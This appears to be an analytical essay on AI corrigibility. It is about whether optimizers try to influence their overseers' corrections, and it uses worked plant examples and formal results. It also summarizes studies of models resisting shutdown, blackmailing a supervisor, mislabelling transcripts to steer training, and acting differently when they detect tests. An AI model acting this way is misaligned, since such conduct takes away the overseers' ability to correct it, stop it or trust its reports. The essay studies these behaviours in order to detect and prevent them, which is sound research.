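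The optimizer may have a reason to disable the off switch before it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the switch is the only source of information about the objective. With other sources, the optimizer might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. At an error rate of 0.1, deferring to the plant's operators is worth 5 units and finding out the truth some other way is worth 6, so the optimizer would give up as much as 1 unit to keep the operators from stopping it while it investigated.

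Defenders of the approach don't claim that it makes obedience unconditional. Milli and colleagues think machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are much better. Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL system will shut down whenever it needs to if it knows the person's values, knows what the person has observed and controls its own shutdown, and if the person never requests shutdown needlessly. Neth sees a dilemma in results of this kind, because assumptions strong enough to allow a proof may not describe real systems, and little can be proved from weaker assumptions that describe more of them.

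A designer could combine the two approaches by making the optimizer learn what people want and forcing it to obey every correction. This works well as long as the optimizer would have deferred anyway. But suppose it becomes 95% sure that a run is good, while the operators still err 10% of the time. Submitting to their decision is then worth 8.5 units, and finishing the run before they can decide is worth 9. The optimizer therefore gains by finishing early, even though it will obey any correction that reaches it.

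## Whether the people behind the channel must be modelled

An optimizer that tries to do what people want needs a human model, and much of what goes wrong with it comes from errors in that model. The other designs need far less. Whether less is enough depends on what the designer asks of the optimizer:

1. It accepts the corrections that arrive.
2. It has no aim of influencing them.
3. It leaves people able to give good ones.

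Work on shutdown often leaves aside deception and the repair of safety equipment. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thornley wants agents that shut down when somebody presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. An agent could meet these conditions while its overseers had no idea what it was doing. Thorstad's version of the problem also leaves out both deception and repair.

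### What each design has to represent

Accepting a correction takes little knowledge of people. The system has to recognize the signal and know what complying with it means, but it doesn't need to know why the user sent it. Carey and Everitt point out that even knowing what complying means can be difficult, because switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other systems may achieve nothing. They would like a shutdown to end the system's influence on the world and return control responsibly to the user.

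A design that removes the aim of influencing corrections must represent whatever its objective or learning rule is supposed to neutralize. The table lists the minimum that each design must represent.

| Design | What it must represent |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule to obey | The signal |
| Q-learning | The actions executed, including those people imposed |
| Hudson's transformation | What would happen if the system refused the signal |
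| Causal indifference | What would happen under each setting of the signal |
| Thornley's neutrality | When the signal arrives, and the expected score for each arrival time |
| Utility indifference | Which outcomes go with a signal, and which with none, after each action |
| Olah and Taylor's fixed-point rule | The probability of a signal given each action |
| Path-specific objectives | How the signal, or people's beliefs, would develop under a default action |
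| Intervening on the wish to stop | What people want |
| CIRL | What people want, what they know and how they decide |

The optimizer's forecasts may need more than this, for instance to predict that operators will cut the power if their button doesn't work. A learner can also come to influence people without representing them, as in the example of the plant's running averages. But most of these designs have objectives that don't include what the operators know. An optimizer built this way can't tell a well-informed correction from an uninformed one, and its score would be the same if it could.

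### Influence that has to remain

It would be simpler if the optimizer could not affect corrections at all. But then corrections would be useless for catching its faults.

Suppose an optimizer can submit a faulty plan or a sound one, and alert operators stop 90% of faulty plans and 10% of sound ones. Submitting a faulty plan instead of a sound one raises the chance of a correction from 10% to 90%. This influence would disappear only if the chance were the same for both plans, say 50%.

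If half the plans are faulty, and alert operators stop 90% of the faulty plans and 10% of the sound ones, a correction from them raises the odds that a plan was faulty from 1:1 to 9:1. A correction from operators who stop half of each kind leaves the odds at 1:1. If a sound plan that goes ahead is worth 10 to the operators, a faulty one −10 and a stopped one 0, the alert operators get 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 4 units per plan on average, and the operators who stop half of each kind get 0.

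Corrections that responded only to things outside the optimizer's control, such as a contaminated delivery, could still be useful without being open to influence. But a correction for the optimizer's own faults has to depend on what the optimizer does, so the designer has to permit some kinds of influence and prevent others. The correction rate doesn't show which kind has occurred. With half the plans faulty, the alert operators stop half of all plans. The rate falls to 0.1 when the chemical plant switches from Open to Screened, and it would fall to the same level if the optimizer stopped submitting faulty plans. A record of when signals arrive looks the same in both cases, so somebody has to find out what the operators could see to know which has happened.

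### When hiding readings saves effort

In the original plant, hiding readings lowered the uncorrected output to 9 units, so an optimizer with no stake in corrections had no reason to do it. Suppose that preparing the reports takes effort, and that skipping that work raises Screened's uncorrected output to 10.5. Corrected runs still yield 2 units, and operators correct half the Open runs and a tenth of the Screened ones, as before.

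| Design | Value of Open | Value of Screened |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 10 | 10.5 |
| Causal indifference, with 5 points for stopping in time | 7.5 | 7.75 |
| Q-learning | 10 | 10.5 |
| Holtman's planning world, where the button does nothing | 10 | 10.5 |
| Hudson's transformation, with δ = 1 | 11 | 11.5 |
| Neutrality, adding both shutdown times, with the same 5 points | 15 | 15.5 |

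All of these designs now choose Screened. The chance that the operators correct a run by stopping it falls from 0.5 to 0.1, though none of the designs aims to lower it. Holding that chance at 0.5 in both modes would leave the figures in the table unchanged, so there is no control incentive on the correction. The optimizer accepts the drop in corrections for a gain of half a unit per run, and it would accept the same drop for a hundredth of a unit.

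An optimizer with no exemption would also choose Screened, which it values at 0.9 × 10.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.65, compared with 6 for Open. The exemption changes why the optimizer hides the readings, but the operators are no better off.

Random behaviour can have similar effects. In Farquhar and colleagues' river experiment, a version of the agent that occasionally acted at random sometimes pushed the person into the water by accident.

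By contrast, the optimizer that runs the plant to satisfy its operators would keep sending the reports. In that plant, Open was worth 5 units and Screened only 3, because operators without readings make more mistakes. Even if the operators valued the saved effort at the full half unit, Screened would be worth only 3.5. The optimizer can weigh the saving against the mistakes because its model includes how the operators decide.

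### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt turn the idea of leaving people able to correct a system into a formal condition. They combine three properties of a policy π, with U measuring how well off people end up:

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever somebody requests it.
- **Vigilance:** people ask for shutdown when they should. If I is what they know and U₀ is how well off they would be after a shutdown, then E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I] must imply H = 0, a request to stop.
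- **Caution:** E[U₀] ≥ 0, where zero is the neutral level.

A policy with all three properties is *shutdown instructable*, and it never leaves people below the neutral level on average. The proof divides situations by what people know. When continuing looks worse than stopping, vigilant people ask for shutdown and an obedient system complies, so the people get U₀. In all other situations, continuing is expected to be at least as good as U₀. The overall average is therefore at least E[U₀], which is zero or more because the policy is cautious.

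The expectations in the vigilance condition use the system's actual policy, including what it will do later. Suppose the plant doctors its readings so that contaminated batches look sound. Operators who trust a doctored reading fail the vigilance condition if continuing is worse than stopping, given how the plant actually produces such readings.

But vigilance does not require people to know much. If the operators at the plant where 60% of batches are sound see no readings, letting every batch run is worth 2 units on average. That is better than stopping, so operators who never press the button count as vigilant. With perfect readings, they would stop every contaminated batch and average 6 units. The guarantee holds in both cases, since it is only that the average will be at least zero. A designer who wants corrections to catch most faults needs a stronger condition than vigilance.

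People may also satisfy the condition by asking for shutdown too often. Carey and Everitt note that someone with no information could be vigilant by always asking for shutdown, and that people who know more about the system's plans can be vigilant with fewer requests.

Carey and Everitt's definition also permits some manipulation. A system could meet it while curing cancer and manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as letting the system continue is better than stopping it. The system could even manipulate people into being vigilant. Because the definition is based on behaviour, a tester can apply it without looking inside the system or working out its intent. The definition always applies to a system together with particular people, so a policy that is safe with one team of operators may be unsafe with another.

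Their Theorem 14 explains why they set the standard so high. If a policy is obedient and keeps people vigilant, letting the system run is at least as good for them as shutting it down, even if what they want changes, as long as they remain vigilant. Conversely, if their vigilance ever lapses, there is some set of wishes under which they would be worse off letting the system run.

### An obedient system that harms its operator

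Carey and Everitt also construct a case in which both utility indifference and causal indifference fail. An operator is equally likely to want a system to continue or to stop. An operator who is not manipulated always asks for what they want. If the system manipulates the operator first, an operator who wants it to stop asks only half the time. The system scores 1 for continuing when nobody has asked it to stop, plus a small bonus γ if it manipulated the operator. It loses a point if it continues after a request to stop.

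Four cases are equally likely:

| What the operator wants | Would manipulation silence a request? | Value to the operator if manipulated | Value if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | No | +1 | +1 |
| Continue | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Stop | No | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | Yes | −3 | 0 |

The average is −1/4 with manipulation and 1/2 without it. (The equations printed with this example in Carey's thesis don't match its description. They make continuing harmful even to an operator who wants it, and the text puts the harm in the last case at 4. I have used +1 and −3 because they reproduce the stated average of −1/4.)

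A compensated optimizer values manipulation at 1 + γ and leaving the operator alone at 1. Causal indifference gives the same values, since an optimizer that obeys every request loses nothing when a request arrives. Both optimizers therefore manipulate the operator whenever γ is positive, and then obey perfectly. An optimizer scored on the operator's own values would leave the operator alone, because manipulation would only make the requests less informative.

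As in the example of the 10.5-unit plant, the task gives slightly more reward for something that also impairs the operator's judgment. Carey and Everitt's proofs for the two kinds of indifference exclude such cases only by making what they call a bridging assumption, that the policies an indifferent optimizer finds best also keep people vigilant. A designer who relies on either proof has to check how each of the actions that are best for the task would affect the people watching. This check requires a model of those people, though the designer could do it before building the optimizer.

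### A constraint that presupposes the answer

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that avoids the bridging assumption by demanding the three properties outright. It chooses the policy that maximizes

E[R] subject to P(C = 0) = 1, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1 and E[U₀] ≥ 0

Here R is any task objective, C = 0 means people are vigilant, and the second constraint is obedience. In the last example, manipulation breaks vigilance in a quarter of cases, so the algorithm rejects manipulation however large γ is. If some policy meets all three constraints, the algorithm returns one that is shutdown instructable.

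To apply it, the system must know how likely people are to be vigilant under every policy it considers. But vigilance depends on U, the measure of what is good for people, and the system is supposed to learn about U from corrections. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this circularity. A designer who had an accurate U could build a system that maximizes it, and instructions would be much less useful. A correctable system was also meant to be safe when its idea of human values was wrong.

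A wrong U can disable the constraint without any visible sign. Suppose U in the example wrongly assigns continuing a value of +1 for every operator. Then, according to U, no operator ever ought to ask for shutdown, so a silenced operator counts as vigilant and the system manipulates the operator to gain γ. It would still obey any request that got through.

However, the constraint does not require a complete account of human values. It depends on whether continuing is worse than stopping in a given situation, and people may stop too often without breaking it. A designer could therefore write a deliberately long list of situations in which the operators must receive a warning and stop the run. If the list caught every contaminated batch and 20% of the sound ones, the plant would be worth 4.8 units per run, the same as with operators who saw every alarming reading. With perfect judgment it would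 be worth 6, so the loss seems acceptable. But the list can contain only faults that somebody foresaw, and people want a correction channel largely for unforeseen ones.

### Knowing what people want is not enough

Even if leaving people able to correct the system requires a model of them, a good model may not be enough. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot can manipulate a user, work out what the user really wants, and then do the opposite of what the user asks, so that the conversation still ends whenever it should. This serves the user's current wishes. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the same behaviour is worth −1, while shutting the chatbot down is worth 0.

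Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a related argument about systems whose goal really is human welfare. Such a system has no reason to destroy the people it serves. It may still have reason to manage the few who can override it, because an override could interrupt a plan it expects to do good, and lowering the chance of one need not harm anyone.

Even when taking control of the overseers harms them, their loss may barely reduce the total for a system whose goal is to maximize everyone's combined welfare. Suppose the system serves a million people and 100 of them can override it. If taking control of those 100 destroyed all of their welfare, the total would fall by 0.01%. If the prospect of an override lowered the expected total by 1%, the system would achieve a higher expected total by taking control.

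Clark's calculation assumes that welfare adds up equally across people, that the harm stays with the captured overseers, and that the system does not expect oversight to correct its mistakes. The last assumption matters most. Suppose the system expects its overseers to catch mistakes that would otherwise lower total welfare by 2%. Taking control would then lose more than it gained, and this loss would not shrink as the population grew. But a system that has learned nearly everything it can about people's wishes may stop expecting its overseers to be useful, the problem of fully updated deference. Clark's assumption also covers mistakes in carrying out the goal, so a system certain of what people want could still value oversight if it doubted its own competence.

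### The case for keeping human models out

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give reasons not to build human models into advanced systems at all. They use the term for models learned from what people say, do or approve of. They distinguish this from what people would want on reflection, for which approval is only a proxy.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding models of people is that they make human checks less independent. For example, people might test a system that designs a public transport network for a new city by running it on invented city data, and find that the designs look good. If the system knows only about transport, the designs are probably good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have found designs that merely look good, and the people checking them use the same judgment that the system has learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant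 compare this with a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

Passing an inspection can be much weaker evidence that a design is good if the system knows about its inspectors. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of candidate designs are good and all of these look good. If 5% of the bad ones also look good by accident, a design that passes inspection is good about 69% of the time. If knowledge of the inspectors lets the system make half the bad designs look good, the figure falls to about 18%. Corrections are the same kind of check, repeated while the system runs, so anything the optimizer learns about its operators' judgment can make the absence of corrections weaker evidence that the system is working well.

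Avoiding human models doesn't eliminate the problem. Designers who keep rejecting odd-looking results and adjusting the system will gradually select for results that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than in a system that models people, because it acts only when people revise the system, not throughout the system's own search.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a programming error could reverse the sign of the objective, in which case they would rather the objective concerned abstract puzzles than human preferences. They think a system that models people accurately is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that uses its model to manipulate them. If a system cares about human values, other parties may threaten those values to extract concessions from it. Detailed models of people might also have morally relevant experiences. Such models might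 contain parts that pursue goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think they add only a little to that risk.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a system that is free to reason about materials and technology but may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. This restriction could make it harder for the system to manipulate its programmers, while leaving it capable of important technical work.

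The restriction would be difficult to enforce. One version needs a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a person or something that people have partly affected. In another, human monitors must approve each new subject before the system thinks about it, which would be exhausting if it proposed one every second. A commenter on the article doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability for safety's sake, and adds that if a system became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, something would already be deeply wrong with it.

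### The case against

Kumar and Garrabrant list several difficulties with avoiding human models. Much useful work is for people, and it is hard to specify a transport network without saying anything about its passengers. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Explicit objectives tend to leave out things people care about, so designers increasingly rely on the machine to work out what they meant. Systems that model humans may also perform better. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should model humans very well or not at all, and should decide which early.

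For many current systems, the choice of training data largely determined whether they would model people. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained in an artificial virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers of language models chose human text, and although they can still leave people out of the objective, that doesn't remove what the model has learned about people.

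Oversight is another source of such knowledge. If people comment on how a system reasons, and not just on its results, it learns something about how they think. A designer who wanted to keep the system ignorant of people would have to give up some of this feedback, which may be the best way to find faulty reasoning.

The 10.5-unit plant is a further objection to relying on ignorance of people for protection, because its optimizer skips the reports without modelling what they are for. With a model of people, it could predict that skipping the reports leaves the operators unable to judge a run. I think the best argument for ignorance is that it limits how skilfully a system can mislead people, so it helps most against deliberate shaping and least against side effects.

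Arbital mentions a compromise in which the system may model some of its programmers' intentions, but not well enough to manipulate them. I doubt there is much room for this, because the system has to know which reading would change the programmers' decision both to report usefully and to mislead them. Whether it informs or misleads depends on its objective, so a model of people seems safest in a system that gains nothing from shaping corrections and has a separate reason to keep people informed.

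### Rules in place of a human model

The designers can sometimes work out beforehand what the operators need and turn the answer into a rule. The plant then has to represent only the rule, and the optimizer doesn't have to model the operators' needs.

Mandatory reporting is the simplest example. A separate recorder can send the readings straight to the control room, so the optimizer can't withhold them or save effort by skipping them. If the optimizer has to prepare the reports itself, the designer can make Open the better choice again by subtracting more than half a unit for each report it omits. The designer has to know roughly how much effort an omission saves, and the penalty must stay outside any compensation for corrections.

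The content of a report is harder to regulate. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes scoring a system separately on waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects and doing its task, with the safety scores weighted to outrank the task score. The truthfulness score is +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise, so a system that sends no messages scores +1. In the plant, skipping the reports would not lower the score for truthfulness or for the off switch.

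Nayebi proves that the combined design leaves people no worse off than the neutral level on average, but the proof assumes that they are vigilant and that shutdown is harmless. Nayebi also proves that without such assumptions, a system can satisfy the criteria for correctability and still do harm on balance. Waiting for approval lets the operators decide on every action, but it doesn't give them enough information to decide well.

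A rule that requires reports to be both true and complete would prevent omissions, but might give the operators more data than they can check. If a report contains 400 readings and the operators have time to check 20 at random, they have a 5% chance of seeing the one that matters. The designer can put known danger signs at the top, but for an unforeseen fault, someone has to judge what the operators would want to know.

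Carey and Everitt suggest training systems to explain the consequences of their plans, or having AI advisers debate a plan's merits. Both could reveal things a fixed report would miss. But Kumar and Garrabrant class debate as an approach with human modelling built in, since the debaters learn what persuades the judge. Debate therefore reintroduces some of the risk the designer wanted to avoid.

Inspections can catch what the reports leave out, provided the optimizer cannot time its behaviour around them. Suppose inspectors visit 5% of runs and subtract a fine if they find readings missing. Hiding readings gains the optimizer half a unit, so the fine has to exceed 10 units to deter it. If the optimizer can foresee four visits out of five, the fine has to exceed 48 units.

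Fines also give the optimizer a reason to study the inspectors, because they make inspection another channel that affects its score, and this channel has no exemption. With a fine of 20, Screened is worth 10.5 − 0.05 × 20 = 9.5, so the plant reports honestly. If it could foresee every visit, it would report honestly only on the inspected runs and average 10.475. It would give up as much as 0.475 units per run to learn the schedule.

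The designer could instead have inspectors pass their findings to the operators without changing the score. An exempted optimizer would then gain nothing by avoiding the inspectors. But it would still hide the readings, so the inspections would help only on the runs they covered. If they covered a quarter of the runs and restored the operators' full view there, the correction rate would be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. That would recover 10 of the 40 corrections lost in every 100 runs.

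Penalties on irreversible effects reduce the harm when a correction comes late or not at all. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Carey and Everitt recommend for caution, penalizes an action for changing how well the system could pursue a range of other goals. Nayebi's version compares the system's beliefs before and after an action on several simple measures, which can include whether the off switch still works. Neither version requires knowing people's actual goals.

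A measure of whether anyone can still stop the batch would count against Rush. Screened is harder to catch, because the plant can start sending reports again at any time. Hiding the readings changes none of the measures unless one of them covers what the operators can see. For tasks with many steps, Nayebi adds a meter for gradual loss of control, which rises after each action by an amount the designer sets. Skipping a report could raise the meter slightly, but only if the designer recognized beforehand that the operators would miss it.

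A penalty that can't keep the operators informed can still give them more time. If the plant had to hold each finished batch in a tank for a day before releasing it, operators who missed the warning during the run could still test the batch and discard it if it was contaminated.

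## Testing whether a system tries to influence its corrections

An optimizer that hides its readings to avoid corrections looks the same to an operator as one that skips them to save effort. A tester can often tell the two apart by changing what a correction would do, or how much the optimizer can influence it, and recording whether the optimizer acts differently before the correction arrives.

### Putting a price on influence

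One test lets the system change the chance of a correction, but doing so lowers its task score. In the original plant, Screened yields one unit less than Open when nobody corrects the run. The tester varies this loss, χ. Without an exemption, Screened is worth 0.9 × (10 − χ) + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 − 0.9χ and Open is worth 6, so the optimizer hides its readings until χ reaches about 3.56. A fully compensated optimizer stops hiding them once χ exceeds zero.

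The most a system will give up to influence its corrections measures the strength of its incentive. If the designer provides only 90% of the compensation, as Holtman did in one experiment, the plant hides its readings whenever χ, the amount it gives up by hiding them, is below about 0.32. The plant would pass a test that only tried χ = 1, so the test needs small values too. It also needs an option like Provoke, because a system with too much compensation will give something up to attract corrections. The labelled questions of Cullen and colleagues and the off-switch gridworld, where disabling the interruption took a detour, are both tests of this kind.

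A system that gives up output to hide its readings may have made a mistake. To check, the tester can repeat the choice with corrections that leave the output unchanged. If the system still gives up output to hide its readings, it has some reason other than the corrections' effect on output. Even if a system never gives up output in 20 trials, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. After 1,000 such trials the limit is 0.3%, which still allows 30 attempts in 10,000 runs.

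In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) ran a similar test on eight language models. Each model picked a number from 1 to 3 and earned that many points, but picking 3 also brought an unwelcome consequence, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight. The severity ran from 0 to 10, with 50 answers at each level. Other prompts offered free time for picking 2. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only five showed a coherent one.

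Such results are hard to interpret. A model that always took the three points and one that never did would both show no trade-off, although an exemption is meant to produce only the first behavior. And if a model's choices follow no stable ranking, what it gives up in one test is a poor guide to what it will give up in another.

### Setting the channel at random

The tester can also remove the system's influence over its corrections and see whether its behaviour changes. In the plant example, a coin toss decides which runs to correct, regardless of what the operators see, and the tester tells the optimizer this. This is a practical version of the swap that Everitt and colleagues use to define a control incentive. Screened is now worth 5.5 and Open 6, so a plant without an exemption stops hiding its readings.

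In a further condition, the tester disconnects the channel altogether. The table shows what the plant would choose.

| Plant | Ordinary corrections | Random corrections | No corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption, Open or Screened | Screened | Open | Open |
| No exemption, Open or Rush | Rush | Rush | Open |
| Full compensation, Open or Screened | Open | Open | Open |
| Full compensation, Screened yields 10.5 | Screened | Screened | Screened |

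Disconnecting the channel exposes Rush, but random corrections do not, because Rush escapes their effect too. In the last row, the plant skips its reports in every condition, as expected if the skipping is a side effect.

An unchanged choice doesn't always mean a side effect, though. A causally indifferent optimizer that counts output in both cases would rush in all three conditions, because it gives corrections a weight of one half regardless of their real probability.

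The optimizer must also believe what the tester tells it. If it suspects that corrections still depend on what the operators see, it keeps hiding the readings until it is about 82% sure that the coin decides. A language model's beliefs about its situation are hard to determine, even from its written reasoning. OpenAI describes a model whose reasoning about the purpose of its tasks had become very elaborate in some scenarios after training. The researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in an evaluation or in training.

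### Influence at no cost

Utility indifference, Hudson's transformation and Thornley's neutrality do not predict whether a system will influence its corrections when it gives up nothing by doing so. A tester should still include options of this kind, since misleading wording is usually one of them.

Giving the system options with no downside also makes the test more sensitive. If the plant lost nothing by hiding readings, even a 1% shortfall in compensation would be enough to make it hide them. The tester can therefore offer such an option under both ordinary and random corrections. A system that hides its readings in nearly every ordinary run but in only half of the random ones could still be strictly indifferent. But a consistent difference suggests that the correction itself affects its choice between otherwise equal options.

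Advice is an important way for a system to influence its corrections without giving anything up. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a scoring rule for conversations in which a user is thinking of shutting down or replacing an AI system, sometimes the model itself. Answers score well if they weigh the decision on its merits and offer to help with the transition, and poorly if they argue against the shutdown with practical-sounding objections, such as the risks of the transition or the money already spent.

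Some of those objections may be true, so a single answer is weak evidence that the model is trying to influence its corrections. A tester could present the same facts twice, once about the model and once about an ordinary database, and compare the advice.

To find out how much harm a side effect does, the tester has to measure how well operators catch faults, which none of these comparisons does. Suppose operators catch 18 of 20 planted faults when they read the full data, but only 8 of 20 when they read the system's summaries. The summaries have made them worse at correcting the system, regardless of why the system worded them that way.

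### Refusing a request that has arrived

Tests of language models have measured whether they obey corrections more thoroughly than whether they try to influence them. *ShutdownMod* cuts off a recording of an agent at work and inserts a request to stop. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature. *ShutdownMod* tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions each from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. With six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, this made 63,000 tests.

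The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

Confusion explains some of these failures. When the researchers sent the same requests as plain text, with no way to check the signature, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23.0%. Agents have some reason to doubt unverified requests, because outsiders can plant them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed real requests, also obeyed 26 of 32 false ones hidden in its task data. Other agents misread the request, including one that took a warning about its budget as a reason to apply its fix quickly. On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the failures came from agents that agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

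Doubt about the sender cannot explain all the failures, since 60.8% of those on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed the request. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the agent's stated reason was that the task came first. That may not be the real reason, but these cases look more like a conflict between the task and the order than a misunderstanding.

These figures do not cover what an agent does before the request. The paper acknowledges that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown.

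### Disabling an announced shutdown

A system may also learn of a coming shutdown while it can still prevent it. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in this position, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* summarizes their results. The models were working through a list of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

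With no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted it 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

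*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal rules for interrupting AI agents, quotes another finding from the study: most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. If the models had a settled aim of avoiding shutdown, it isn't obvious why the placement of the instruction would matter.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar test and examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem at once, so saving its work first counted as a failure. By this measure, it complied 7% of the time with no instruction about shutdown and 84% of the time when the prompt told it to allow shutdown.

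A revised prompt told Gemini that shutdown took precedence over everything else and that it should keep asking for problems. The second instruction mattered because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether as its way of accepting the shutdown. With both instructions, compliance rose to 100% across 1,000 episodes. It stayed at 100% when the prompt added that a newer model would replace Gemini and that Gemini's own copy would be wiped. The same instructions also eliminated shutdown resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

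The model's reasoning also suggested confusion. It included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the failures with no instruction about shutdown, and in 89% of the failures with the warning.

In another version, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does, but they do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

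A commenter on the investigators' post objects that the models still reasoned in the way that worries people, because they inferred that a shutdown would stop them from finishing the task and prevented it unless a clear instruction outweighed that reason. One investigator replies that a goal from the prompt is much less dangerous than a lasting one, because developers can also write constraints into the prompt.

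The commenter's point seems more important for judging an exemption. The chemical plant has no survival drive either, yet it hides its readings. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' study also gives incomplete tasks as the cause. If a control incentive arose from the task, resistance would disappear once the task was complete, but a model that was merely unsure which instruction took priority would behave the same way.

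### Influence before the decision

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests agents on more ordinary work. In one of its seven tasks, an agent has to preserve a training run that a cost-control system is about to end. It can save a copy and request an extension, as the rules require, or tamper with the shutdown controls. The other tasks offer different shortcuts, such as taking credits from another team's budget.

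Eight versions of each task vary one condition at a time. One version permits the shortcut, and another permits it but makes it useless, so comparing them should show whether its usefulness affects how often agents take it. Across ten models, agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the 86. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

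This suggests that the agents took shortcuts to finish the task, since they did so mostly when nothing else would work. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label describes an action, not its cause. The 5.1% figure covers budgets and computing quotas as well as shutdown controls, so it does not measure how often agents interfere with corrections.

In a scenario that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, a Claude 4 model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat makes sense only as a way of changing the supervisor's decision, so neither a misread signal nor a side effect can explain it.

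It is less clear why the models made the threat. Most still used blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would pursue the same goals as they did. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, Lynch and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation. Faulty reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up might also have contributed.

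*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, contains the clearest evidence that a model aimed to influence corrections. A model acting as a judge had to label transcripts by whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the other model had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Developers can use such labels as training data, so the judge is part of the channel through which they correct later models.

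The experiment varied only the prompt's description of how the judge's labels would be used. When the stated use of "non-compliant" labels was to train the refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. It did so in 16.7% of calls when "compliant" labels had that stated use instead, and in 27.8% when no consequence was stated. Reversing the consequence reduced Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so a misunderstanding of either cannot explain the change.

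Some judges gave the wrong label even when they could decline. A stricter definition of non-compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7%, mainly because the model then often gave no valid label.

Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the lower rates for other companies' models, such as 11.1% for GPT-5.5, do not show that those models are more reliable in general. The judge was also shaping the correction of a later model, which was not necessarily its own successor, although Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned as if it were.

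Training also corrects a model, and the model's own conduct determines the correction. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally takes this into account, reasoning, for example, that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The tests did not mention training, and the researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning.

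GLM-5.3 appeared to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman suspect that this habit grew out of reasoning during training about how to earn reward, and they warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. The transcripts show that the model can think about this channel unprompted. To find out whether it acts to influence the channel, a tester would have to vary whether episodes count towards training, tell the model which ones do, and compare its behaviour.

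### Systems that recognize the test

All of these comparisons assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that invited cheating and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative.

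Lynch and colleagues report a related effect. Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0%. The rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test.

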